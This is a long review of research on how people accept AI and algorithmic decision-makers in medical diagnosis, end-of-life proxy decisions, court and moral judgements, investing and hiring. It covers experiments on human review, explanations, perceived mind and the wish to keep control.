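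In further experiments, some participants saw a simple diagram of the diagnostic process. For the algorithm, the diagram showed a program comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous moles. In one experiment, people who saw no diagram were 0.57 points less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor, and the diagrams reduced this gap to 0.01. In another, the gap shrank from 1.08 to 0.58 points. The remaining gap is hard to attribute to opacity, because participants who had seen a diagram reported almost as much understanding of the algorithm as of the doctor.

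The field study ran Google advertisements for a real skin cancer detection app. One version stated only that an algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that the algorithm compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. The advertisements appeared 14,013 times, and the click rate was 3.29% without the explanation and 6.36% with it. However, clicking takes far less commitment than accepting a diagnosis. The explanation also didn't include the app's accuracy, so an equally clear description of a poor app might have attracted as many clicks.

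### Adding a doctor

Hospitals can keep a doctor in charge of the final decision more easily than they can change what patients believe about machines. In the 2019 experiments, keeping a doctor in charge removed the preference for a human provider, but later results are less favourable. *Psychological Responses to and Acceptance of Medical AI* (Han, 2026) adapted the skin cancer scenario to compare a doctor, an AI system and the two working together. Willingness to use the service differed only between the doctor alone and the AI alone. Participants trusted the doctor most, the combination less and the AI least. They were also more likely to want a second opinion when AI was involved, even alongside a doctor.

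People accept an AI service more readily when a doctor is involved, but they can be less accepting of a doctor who uses AI. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,762 American adults. Participants trusted a doctor less, and were less inclined to seek care, when the description mentioned that the doctor used AI. Both ratings were lowest when the doctor used it "extensively".

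Estimates of how much human control matters also vary. In the German experiment, letting the AI decide alone lowered support for its use in diagnosis by 0.41 points. Support fell by 0.78 points if the AI made more mistakes than doctors, and by 0.86 if doctors could neither trace nor monitor its decisions. Kühne and colleagues call the last feature transparency, but it also covers monitoring by doctors, so their finding that autonomy matters little may understate how much people want a doctor to oversee the AI. They also describe a Danish study of about 1,000 adults by Ploug and colleagues, in which respondents cared most about whether physicians kept ultimate responsibility when a hospital used AI.

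Some patients want contact with a doctor even if it means getting worse information. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use* (2025), patients in consultations about surgery were asked to choose between a physician with poorer information and an AI system, such as ChatGPT, with significantly better information but no contact with a physician. All groups preferred the physician, including those whose consultation involved ChatGPT. This result is closer to strict aversion than those of the 2019 experiments, because patients were told that the AI's information was better. But the AI option ruled out any conversation with a physician, and a patient facing surgery may want reassurance as well as facts.

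Having a choice can also make AI more acceptable. In a 2020 American study by Juravle and colleagues, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), telling people that AI was better at diagnosis did not raise their trust in it. Trust rose sharply when people could choose between the AI and a doctor, even though the researchers nudged them heavily towards the AI. Similarly, in the forecasting experiments, people were much more willing to use a model when they could adjust its output slightly.

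### Experiments in which AI does as well or better

The margin in favour of doctors can be narrow. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023) reports an American experiment in which 52.9% of participants chose a human doctor and 47.1% chose an AI clinic. People were more likely to choose the clinic if their own doctor told them that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists. For someone otherwise evenly split, the reported effect would raise the chance of choosing the clinic from 50% to about 60%. A promise that clinic staff would listen to the patient's values and goals would raise it to about 56%. The second result fits uniqueness neglect, but it may partly reflect a wish for human attention, since people would do the listening.

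People rate chatbots' answers even more favorably when they don't know who wrote them. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues collected patients' questions and asked participants to rate answers from doctors and from AI. Jikguard's *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* reports that participants found the AI answers significantly more trustworthy than the doctors'. Participants were about equally inclined to follow advice from doctors, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers. When the researchers labeled answers at random, participants trusted accurate AI answers more if they were labeled as a doctor's.

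*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a review, also found that people often preferred the AI's answer in a direct comparison. In one of the studies it reviewed, published in 2023, health professionals chose the chatbot's answer 78.6% of the time. They were not patients, however, and they were judging written answers, not deciding whether to let a chatbot choose a treatment.

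Some people may be more comfortable consulting a machine than a doctor. In *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* (2026), participants reported less stress after a consultation with a simulated AI (average score 52) than after one with a human physician (64). Longoni and colleagues suggested in 2020 that patients might prefer algorithms for stigmatised conditions such as sexually transmitted diseases. Uniqueness neglect does not explain that preference, since patients with these conditions are as individual as any others.

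### Differences between medical tasks

In the German experiment, average support for AI was almost the same for diagnosis and treatment, and each feature of the system had similar effects on both. In the 2019 experiments, participants also resisted AI in screening, triage and surgery. If uniqueness neglect determined which tasks people will hand over, they should resist AI most where good care depends most on the individual, and choosing a treatment usually depends more on the patient's circumstances and wishes than reading a scan does.

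People do distinguish between more specific tasks. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults in May 2026 for which tasks they would trust only a human provider:

| Task | Would trust only a human |
|---|---|
| Adjusting medicines | 62.9% |
| Addressing concerns about medicines | 57.5% |
| Emotional support | 54.8% |
| Judging whether a medicine is necessary | 53.3% |
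| Interpreting laboratory data, medication or health records | 50.9% |
| Dietary advice | 31.8% |

Dietary advice met the least resistance, although uniqueness neglect would predict strong resistance because good dietary advice depends heavily on a person's habits, tastes and illnesses. The idea that people trust algorithms with objective tasks does not fit well either, since interpreting laboratory data depends more on measurable facts than planning meals does. The ranking seems to match the tasks' possible harm more closely, but the tasks differ in other ways too, and many people are used to getting dietary advice without seeing a professional.

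Emotional support, the item closest to psychotherapy, ranked third, ahead of reading medical data. But 10.1% of the same sample had used AI for mental health or emotional support in the previous three months, although most people would reserve such support for humans.

Support for using AI to read scans is fairly broad, as long as the question isn't about replacing the radiologist. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), 59.3% of 12,986 hospital patients supported using AI to analyse X-ray images.

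In triage, people's willingness to follow an AI depends partly on what it tells them. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI that told them they needed no medical care than one that found something wrong. Han's participants similarly worried more about a missed cancer than about a false alarm, particularly when AI was involved. Patients are equally unusual whichever answer they get, so uniqueness neglect alone does not predict the difference. A simpler explanation is that a false all-clear does more harm, because it may let a disease progress unnoticed, whereas a false alarm usually leads to another test.

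Uniqueness neglect predicts how people will respond to changes within one task, such as a promise of personalised care, better than it predicts which tasks they will accept. Almost any medical decision has something personal about it, so researchers can use uniqueness neglect to explain many refusals afterwards.

### An AI agent as proxy at the end of life

Decisions about resuscitation are an especially hard case because they depend on the patient's values, a mistake may be fatal, and the patient may be unable to review the decision when the time comes. In advance care planning, people record their wishes for such situations and may name a proxy to speak for them. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) explored whether an AI agent could take on the proxy's role.

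Four workshops in Singapore involved 15 people aged 41 to 68, most of whom had personal or family experience of serious illness. Participants told an agent built on the language model GPT-4o what mattered to them in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain or cost they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. For each, they decided whether they would want CPR, read the agent's recommendation and reasons, and gave feedback that shaped its next recommendation.

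Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (87%), but its recommendation matched their original choice in only 56 (75%). In the other nine, the agent recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they accepted its view after reading its reasons. An agent meant to represent a patient's wishes could therefore end up changing them. The nine changes of mind may reflect useful second thoughts, since several participants felt the agent had helped them think through their wishes, but they may also be a form of automation bias.

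Sim and colleagues cite evidence that human proxies misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases, but they did not test human proxies alongside the agent. The agent also had an easier task than most human proxies, because it had received each participant's priorities minutes earlier, while human proxies often have to rely on old conversations in circumstances nobody foresaw.

Some participants wanted the agent to help them work out their own preferences, rehearse difficult decisions or start conversations with their family. Others wanted it to be a legal proxy that could defend their wishes against relatives or doctors. One woman said she would trust the agent over a doctor because she believed the law would oblige the doctor to attempt resuscitation. One man recalled that in the panic of his mother's last hours he had told the doctor the opposite of what she wanted. For people with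 such experiences, an agent's lack of emotion can be an advantage. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), a review of the ethical literature, also lists relief for families among the arguments in favour. The arguments against include dehumanised decisions and threats to patients' autonomy.

These results partly fit uniqueness neglect, since the agent used each person's own values, and this kind of personalised care removed resistance in the 2019 study. But feeling understood did not make everyone willing to delegate. Some participants wanted a doctor or relative to approve the agent's recommendations. One man agreed with the agent in four of the five scenarios but insisted that a decision about life support was too painful for a "bot" to make.

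## Scenario experiments on legal and moral decisions

The man who would not leave a decision about life support to a "bot" usually agreed with it, so he can hardly have thought it incompetent. Refusals like his are common when a decision is legal or moral, and people often mix several objections in their answers. Someone who rejects a robot judge may expect it to reach worse verdicts. They may think that a machine lacks standing, meaning that it has no right to sentence a person however good its verdicts are. Or they may worry that nobody will be held responsible for a wrong verdict. Evidence of accuracy could settle the worry about bad verdicts, and making an official liable for mistakes could settle the worry about responsibility, but neither would give a machine standing.

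### Procedural fairness

People care about how a court reaches a decision as well as what it decides. Psychologists measure the fairness of the process, called procedural fairness, by asking people how fair it seems to them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) review this research in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* and identify having a voice and getting an explanation as two sources of perceived fairness that matter for algorithms.

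Having a voice means being able to present one's side of the case. A good argument may change the decision, but people also rate a process as fairer when they could speak, even if their words had little influence, because the opportunity shows respect and treats them as members of the community. They do have to feel that someone listened. Explanations reassure people that the judge considered their arguments impartially, and the losing side usually wants an explanation more than the winning side. People who think a court treated them fairly are more likely to accept its ruling and recognise its authority, whether or not the process was fair.

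The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that adjudication is distinctive because the affected person takes part by offering proofs and reasoned arguments. On this view, a machine that cannot respond to reasons cannot hold a real hearing, even if it records every word. People might still value a hearing before a machine. Earlier research had found that they apply social rules to computers, although they know that such rules make no sense for machines. For example, they rate a computer more gently when the same computer collects the rating.

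### A hearing before an algorithm

Chen and colleagues tested this in September 2020 with 1,710 Americans, sampled to resemble the national population. Each read one story about a man called John Smith. In one version he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, in another he asked for bail after police found marijuana in his car, and in a third he faced 5 to 15 years in prison for manslaughter. He lost every time. The stories also varied in three other ways:

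- Either a human or an algorithm made the decision. Both had a description that stressed their competence.
- John either had a hearing or did not. In a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.
- The reasoning was either interpretable or too complex to describe simply. Interpretable reasoning followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted.

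On a 7-point scale, participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and interpretable reasoning by about the same amount. A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. The algorithm lowered the rating by 0.58 points, while a hearing and interpretable reasoning each raised it by about 0.29 points. The algorithm's effect was small in both experiments, with a d of about −0.24 in the first and −0.33 in the second, estimated from the standard errors.

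The hearing improved participants' views of the algorithm about as much as their views of the human judge, so they saw some value in speaking to a machine. The effect may be larger than measured, because about a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing.

Chen and colleagues propose "algorithmic offsetting", which means making up for the lower perceived fairness of an algorithm by giving it a better procedure. In the second experiment, a hearing and interpretable reasoning together add about 0.58 points to perceived fairness, which is the size of the gap between human and algorithmic judges. An algorithmic judge that offers both would therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who offers neither, but less fair than a human judge who offers both. Offsetting could matter for disputes that courts now settle on paper, without a hearing.

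The researchers thought people might accept an algorithm more readily for the refund, which involved less money and no moral judgement, than for the prison sentence. The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, but the differences between these gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The estimates are also so imprecise that the gap could be as much as 0.65 points wider for sentencing than for refunds, so the experiment provides little evidence that stakes make no difference.

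Chen and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much participants' other beliefs about the decision-maker explained why the algorithm seemed less fair. Participants had also judged how accurate the decision-maker was, whether it had considered all the facts, whether it understood John's perspective and whether John would feel he had a voice. In the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the fairness gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and voice for 2%.

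These figures suggest that people mainly expect an algorithm to decide worse, and that they might change their minds if it proved accurate. However, a mediation analysis cannot show which belief came first. Participants had read that both the judge and the algorithm could predict risks "to a very high degree of accuracy". Someone who disliked the idea of a robot judge may have rated it lower on every question, much as participants in the German hospital experiment seemed to base all their answers on one general impression. The analysis adjusted for participants' trust in legal authorities but not for their attitudes to machines.

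### A divorce case of one's own

In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) asked 608 Americans in one experiment and 1,214 in another, all recruited through Mechanical Turk, to imagine their own divorce. In the scenario, each participant and their partner had agreed to separate. Some participants read that an experienced judge at the local court would handle the case, and others that a fully automated AI system would apply the legislation and earlier rulings.

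Participants rated the judge's trustworthiness, fairness, predictability and freedom from bias, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one trust score from 1 to 9. In the larger experiment, the human judge scored 6.58 and the algorithm 5.65 (d = −0.53). Willingness to submit the case to the court, on a scale from 1 to 11, averaged 8.30 with the human judge and 5.36 with the algorithm (d = −1.04). The smaller experiment produced almost the same averages. Participants were more willing to submit the case to a human judge even though they expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper.

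People trusted the algorithm less than a human judge, but its trust score was still above the middle of the scale. Their willingness to use it fell about twice as far as their trust, measured in standard deviations, so lower trust may not be the only thing that deters people from going before an algorithm. Participants read nothing about how accurate either judge was, so the results show aversion only in the loose sense.

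The experiments also varied the complexity of the divorce. One version was simple, another added technical details such as a mortgage, an inheritance and unequal shares of property, and a third added emotional details such as the partner's mental health problems. The added details did not change the legal outcome. In both experiments, participants trusted the algorithm less in the emotional case than in the simple one, but technical details did not significantly affect their trust in it. In the larger experiment, both kinds of complexity lowered trust in the human judge.

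This pattern fits the finding by Castelo and colleagues that people credit algorithms with logic but not with feeling. But the pattern is weak. The combination of judge and type of case explained 1% or less of the variation in trust and had no significant effect on willingness to go to court. Most people who didn't want an algorithm for a painful divorce didn't want one for a simple divorce either.

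### A brief human review

In some American states, judges already receive algorithmic sentencing recommendations but make the decision themselves. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested how fair this arrangement seems. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. Some of the human reviews were thorough and others brief, according to the Dutch law journal NJB's announcement of a talk on the research (*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*).

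Participants again saw the algorithm alone as less fair than a human judge. Even minimal human review removed the difference. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which an official who barely looks at a case makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. In the forecasting experiments, letting people adjust a model's forecasts slightly made them about as willing to use it as letting them adjust the forecasts more.

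Other experiments support part of this result. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 264 participants judged a fully automated legal decision less fair than a human one, but a joint decision by a human and an AI system about as fair. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, online participants also rated full automation lowest and saw no difference between a human deciding alone and a human who mostly followed an algorithm. But they gave the highest ratings to procedures in which an algorithm assisted a human who stayed closely involved. So people sometimes care how much work the reviewer does, although they seem to rate a decision with a token reviewer as highly as one made by a human alone.

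People's judgments of fairness may depend more on whether software can impose a decision than on whether software is used at all. Yalcin and colleagues describe research by Ayelet Sela on online dispute resolution, in which people rated the process after taking part. Participants saw it as fair when software mediated, helping the two sides to agree, and as unfair when software arbitrated and imposed a result.

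Explanations can also help when no human reviews the decision. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, find that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. A reason is meant to justify the result to the person it affects, unlike the interpretable reasoning in the John Smith stories, where a flowchart shows how the algorithm reached its result.

### Life-and-death decisions

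In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) report nine studies of life-and-death decisions and parole decisions. They recruited participants in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk. In most of the studies, each participant read about either a human or a machine and rated on a 5-point scale how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make the decision.

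In the driving study, either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death choices on the road. In the parole study, the decision-maker was either a state committee or a supercomputer called CompNet. In the medical story, a child would probably be paralysed without an operation that had a 5% chance of killing him. His parents could not be reached, so either a doctor or a computer system decided to operate. In the military story, either an officer or a computer ordered a drone strike on a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb.

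| Decision and outcome | Human | Machine | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, no outcome given | 4.33 | 2.80 | −1.60 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 | 1.80 | −1.61 |
| Operation, the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | −0.79 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | −1.26 |
| Operation, the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | −0.62 |

These effects are large, several times the size of those in the John Smith experiments. Part of the difference may come from the question, since Bigman and Gray asked whether the machine should decide at all, while Chen and colleagues asked about the fairness of an existing procedure. The descriptions also favoured the humans in some studies. The parole committee included legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives, whereas CompNet was a general-purpose computer that agencies used for calculations and decisions. Participants also read that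 parole depends partly on remorse and victims' emotional testimony. They could reasonably have concluded that the committee was better qualified.

Bigman and Gray also told participants how the decisions turned out, to test whether people reject machines because they imagine them making terrible decisions. In the medical story, participants still preferred the doctor when the operation succeeded and Jason recovered. In another drone study with 485 participants, half read that the strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to a few civilians. This good outcome made the decision more acceptable whether the officer or the machine had made it, but it did not significantly reduce the officer's advantage.

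Bigman and Gray conclude that the aversion does not depend on bad outcomes. It could still depend on expected performance, because one successful operation shows little about how a machine will choose next time. A participant could be glad that Jason recovered and still think the computer had been lucky.

### Perceived mind

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to people's beliefs about machines' minds. Research on mind perception distinguishes two kinds of ability that people attribute to others. Agency is the ability to think, plan and act on intentions, and experience is the ability to feel emotions and sensations such as fear or pain. Most accounts of moral judgement stress agency, but Bigman and Gray argue that experience also matters because people expect a moral decision-maker to feel empathy for those who may be hurt.

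In the parole study, participants rated the committee 3.88 out of 5 for agency and CompNet 2.73. The gap in experience was much wider, with 3.70 for the committee and 1.20 for CompNet. In mediation analyses, these beliefs statistically accounted for much of the aversion, and in several studies for all of it. Some of the stories described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", but a repeat of the drone study without that phrase produced similar results (d = −1.03).

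If a perceived lack of feeling causes the aversion, a machine that seems to feel should be more acceptable. Bigman and Gray tested this by having 240 people listen to a recording of the medical computer. For some it spoke expressively and said it could experience emotions, and for others it spoke flatly and said it could not. The expressive version raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptance barely changed, at 2.43 and 2.29. The researchers suggest that a machine with feelings may seem creepy, which would cancel out the benefit. The test was weak, because even the expressive machine scored below 2 out of 5 for experience. The evidence that perceived mind explains the aversion still rests mostly on correlations between participants' answers.

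Chatbots may have changed people's ideas about machine minds since 2018, but it is not clear that using them makes people more willing to accept machines as judges. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, found no significant association between people's views on legal AI and either their personal use of generative AI or their self-rated knowledge of AI.

People do not always hold machines to stricter moral standards than humans. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes research by Michael Laakasuo in which people may have found it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey in order to respect a patient's autonomy. People can therefore prefer humans as moral decision-makers without condemning every moral choice a machine makes.

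### Advice and expertise

Two changes did reduce the aversion. In one study, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation. Of these, 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and only 4 chose the computer alone. Most people therefore wanted the computer's help as long as a human made the decision.

The other change was to give the computer a higher success rate. Another 201 participants chose between the doctor and the computer after reading their success rates. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% chose the computer. The share rose to 72% when the computer succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%. The remaining 28% chose the doctor despite a failure rate five times as high, which is aversion in the strict sense.

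When participants judged only one decision-maker, however, a better record made no significant difference to acceptance. In that version, 482 people read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and then each rated either a doctor or a computer with a success rate of 75% or 95%. The stated average gave them the information needed to see the advantage of a computer that succeeded 95% of the time. That computer scored 2.63, compared with 2.94 for a doctor who succeeded 75% of the time, though this difference could be due to chance.

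### Fear of human bias

Machines might appeal more to people who distrust human decision-makers. In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested that law could seem more impartial if computers took over much of judges' work. Unless someone had programmed it to be biased, he argued, a computer would give the same result on the same facts regardless of a person's race or wealth. Modern systems can also acquire bias by learning from past human decisions.

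*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) treats perceived impartiality as a reason people might accept AI to decide who gets limited resources. A 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, as described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, offers some support for this in legal cases. It found a general aversion to AI judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority did. AI judges also received slightly more social approval in cases where fairness was the central issue.

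Similarly, in the 2026 experiments on human review, adding a reviewer closed the whole fairness gap among White and conservative participants but only part of it among Black liberals. People who expect human judges to be biased have less reason to find a human reviewer reassuring. This would explain both results, although neither study seems to have tested it directly. However, Black liberals still rated the algorithm alone as less fair than a human judge.

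In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an experiment on redistributing money, more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, but concern about biased decisions did not explain the preference. Yet participants judged decisions more favourably when a human had made them. They rated a decision mainly by whether it benefited them and matched their own idea of fairness.

### Worse decisions, lack of standing and lack of responsibility

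Participants' choices between a doctor and a machine with stated success rates provide the clearest evidence on whether people reject machines because they expect worse decisions. When the rates were equal, 93% chose the doctor, so most had some reason other than the stated odds. When the machine's rate was 20 percentage points higher, 28% still chose the doctor. Most participants therefore cared about their other reasons, but less than about a large difference in the chance that a child recovers. The 28% may have had a firmer objection, or they may not have believed the figures.

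Evidence that isolates standing is harder to find. Sunstein and Gaffe list moral or emotional qualms about judgement by algorithms separately from the belief that human experts know things an algorithm does not. But in most of the experiments above, a participant with either attitude would give the same answer. Bigman and Gray's ratings of perceived mind don't separate the two attitudes, because someone who thinks a machine cannot feel may conclude that it has no right to decide or that it will overlook suffering and decide badly. In the John Smith experiments, the four beliefs measured accounted for about 71% of the fairness gap. The rest could reflect a lack of standing, a lack of responsibility or something else.

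Human review addresses all three objections at once, since a reviewer can correct mistakes, has the standing to decide and can take the blame. Comparing brief with thorough review helps separate these objections. If people wanted a reviewer mainly to catch errors, a thorough review should reassure them more than a brief one. It did not in the 2026 experiments, which suggests that participants cared more about having a human formally in charge. However, *Fair governance with humans and machines* found a preference for close human involvement, which is evidence against this interpretation. Participants in the 2026 experiments may also have assumed that even a brief review would catch the worst errors.

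The objection based on responsibility has the least direct evidence. In three of their studies, Bigman and Gray asked, among other questions, how much compensation the victims' families deserved, but the results were less clear than they had hoped. In a later article, discussed in Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, they and two colleagues argued that people's views on whether robots can bear moral responsibility will affect public policy. That leaves open whether these views make people less willing to delegate.

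In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) surveyed Americans about 100 tasks, ranging from cleaning a house to medical diagnosis, and collected 992 usable responses. Each person considered one task and chose among no AI help, AI assistance, AI leading with human help, and full automation. They also rated separately whether they trusted the AI's ability, whether they trusted it to protect their interests and share their values, and whether "someone needs to be held accountable" for mistakes.

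Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the AI's ability and in its values. It did not correlate significantly with the need for accountability or with the harm a failure would cause. On average, participants did not prefer full automation for any of the 100 tasks.

This is evidence against the idea that responsibility determines which tasks people delegate, but the question did not quite capture the objection. Respondents were asked whether someone must answer for a mistake, not whether anyone would if an AI made it. A person can think accountability is essential for a surgical robot and assume the hospital would answer for its mistakes. The survey also had only about ten responses per task.

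A direct test would keep the algorithm and its success rate the same and vary only who is held responsible for its mistakes. Some participants might read that a named official must pay compensation and could lose their job, while others read that nobody is liable. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

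## Experiments with real payoffs in investing, hiring and moral choices

People lose nothing by rejecting a robot judge in a hypothetical scenario. They may choose differently when refusing an algorithm costs them money, or when the decision really affects a charity or another participant. Economists have tested this by paying participants according to the outcome, or by carrying out what they chose. Several of these experiments found little aversion to algorithms, and in some, participants handed more decisions to an AI system than to another person. But the experiments usually differ from the hypothetical scenarios in other ways too. The human alternative is often a stranger instead of a doctor or a judge, and participants make the decision themselves instead of judging who should make it.

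### Choosing a fund manager

In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) had young adults act as investors and tie their earnings to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. The participants cared about returns and had no strong preference about who earned them. After a mistake, they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the human, unlike participants in the 2015 forecasting experiments. In *Robo-advice and the future of delegated investment*, Merkle (2020) found that investors favoured the algorithm both at first and in the long run, although the share choosing it dipped after poor investments. Mistakes may damage an algorithm's reputation less in investing than in other fields because people expect some losses.

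Participants did move to the algorithm more slowly than they should have, because they could not tell skill from luck, which is hard to do. Suppose an algorithm earns 2 percentage points a year more than a human manager on average, and the returns of each vary independently with a standard deviation of 15 points. If returns follow a bell curve, the human will still do better in about 46% of years and has a 38% chance of a higher average return over a decade. An investor who switches to whichever manager did better last year will often leave the algorithm, even if they don't dislike algorithms.

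Niszczota and Kaszás (2020), in *Robo-investment aversion*, seem to contradict this. They ran five experiments with 3,828 people recruited through Mechanical Turk and report an average effect of d = −0.39 against algorithms. However, three of the five were scenario experiments. Participants rated, on a 5-point scale, whether a fund manager or a computer algorithm should be free to exclude companies from a portfolio. In one experiment, they also rated whether the manager or algorithm should be free to buy more shares in morally controversial industries. Ratings were lower for the algorithm in all three experiments (d = −0.25, −0.58 and −0.81).

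In the fourth experiment, 705 people saw charts of past share prices and chose either a group of people with investment knowledge or a neural network to predict later prices. Anyone who picked the more accurate adviser received a bonus that doubled their pay. The aversion disappeared, with 52% choosing the algorithm.

The bonus may not explain this result, because the question had changed too. Forecasting a price from a chart is a narrower job than deciding which companies a pension fund may own, and someone might trust an algorithm with the first but not the second. Participants may also have believed that the neural network was more accurate. To remove that belief, the researchers told another 743 people that the humans and the algorithm had performed about equally well. This time 57% chose the humans. People therefore seem to have a mild preference for humans, which a belief in the algorithm's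 accuracy may have hidden in the fourth experiment. This preference isn't aversion in the strict sense, because nobody had told participants that the algorithm was better. It was also nearly absent among participants who owned mutual funds (d = −0.10, against −0.54 for those who did not).

Niszczota and Kaszás expected the preference for a human to be strongest for controversial shares. In the scenario experiment that compared controversial and ordinary shares, aversion to algorithms was instead stronger for ordinary ones. In the experiment with the bonus, 48% chose the algorithm for controversial shares and 57% for ordinary ones, as predicted, but the last experiment found no difference. Together, these results give little support to the idea that a moral element in an investment puts people off algorithms.

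In other investment experiments, people favoured algorithms more strongly. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (2022), clients were most willing to delegate to an investment algorithm, followed by finance professionals whose pay depended on the client's result, and then professionals on a fixed fee. Clients who tended to shift blame onto others delegated more, while those who made good investment decisions themselves delegated less.

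### Customers of robo-advisers

Robo-advisers are online services that ask customers about their goals and risk tolerance, then recommend or manage a portfolio. Customers have real savings at stake, often for years. According to Merkle, the average client holds about $20,000 with a robo-adviser and uses it alongside other investments. Most clients have therefore delegated only part of their investing to these algorithms.

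According to Merkle's summary, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied actual users and found that robo-advice helped investors avoid common errors, such as chasing trends and selling winning shares too early while keeping losing ones too long (the disposition effect). An unintended effect was that users logged in and traded more often, so they paid more attention to their investments than before, even though they had delegated part of the work. Investors with poorly diversified portfolios benefited most, but they are also the hardest for robo-advisers to attract.

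Records of robo-advisers' users cannot show how many people refuse to use them. Merkle warns that early customers are a self-selected group who find online advice appealing. The market has grown more slowly than its promoters hoped. One forecast said robo-advisers would manage $8 trillion by 2020, but they managed closer to $1 trillion in 2019 and still less than $2 trillion in 2025. In most countries, fewer than 1% of people used a robo-adviser when Merkle wrote.

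Low take-up is poor evidence of aversion, however, because people who don't use a service may never have heard of it. In late 2019 Merkle surveyed a representative sample of 2,061 German adults. Only 29% had some idea of what an investment algorithm was, and 2% had invested with a robo-adviser. Among all respondents, 66% saw algorithms as an aid to human managers rather than as competitors, compared with 59% of those aged 34 and under.

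Some firms have responded by adding human advisers. Betterment, one of the first robo-advisers, began offering them alongside its algorithm. Early reports suggested that customers seldom used such services, but Merkle notes that these customers had signed up for advice without a human. People may value being able to reach an adviser even if they rarely call, much as participants in the forecasting experiments valued being able to change the model's forecasts, even if only by a few points.

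Records from these mixed services, which combine an algorithm with human advisers, could also help separate distaste for algorithms from doubts about their ability. In *Algorithm Aversion: Theory and Evidence from Robo-advice*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) set out to estimate both using one such service. Antoniou later tried to draw the same distinction in an online experiment, but customers of a mixed service have their own money invested.

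### Hiring, forecasting and the wish to decide for oneself

Investors who choose between two managers give up control either way, but in many other experiments the alternative to the algorithm is the participant's own judgement. Participants in those experiments may refuse the algorithm because they want to keep control, whatever they think of algorithms. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) tested this in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, using two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants separately stated how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

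The comparison allows an inference that a study of the AI alone would not. Reluctance to delegate can be split into two parts:

reluctance to use the AI = wish to keep control + dislike of the AI

reluctance to use the human = wish to keep control + dislike of the human agent

Suppose that delegating would earn a participant €2 more, but that they would need €3 to give up control to anyone and a further €1 to give it to another person. They would refuse to delegate to either, because €2 is less than the €3 they need for the AI and the €4 they need for a person. A researcher who had offered only the AI would record algorithm aversion, although this participant has no objection to the AI as such. Subtracting €3 from €4 removes the wish for control and leaves €1, which is how much more the participant dislikes delegating to a person than to the AI. In the experiments, this difference also favoured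 the AI.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that much of what looks like distrust of algorithms may come from a general preference for making decisions oneself. If they are right, evidence that an algorithm is accurate will persuade fewer people than its designers expect, because doubt about accuracy is not the main obstacle.

The subtraction does not prove that the shared part is a love of control. That part would also include disbelief in the stated record, a dislike of depending on anyone, and overconfidence, since a participant who reads that an agent does better on average may still expect to beat it. Feedback about a person's own results can correct overconfidence, but not a wish to decide for its own sake.

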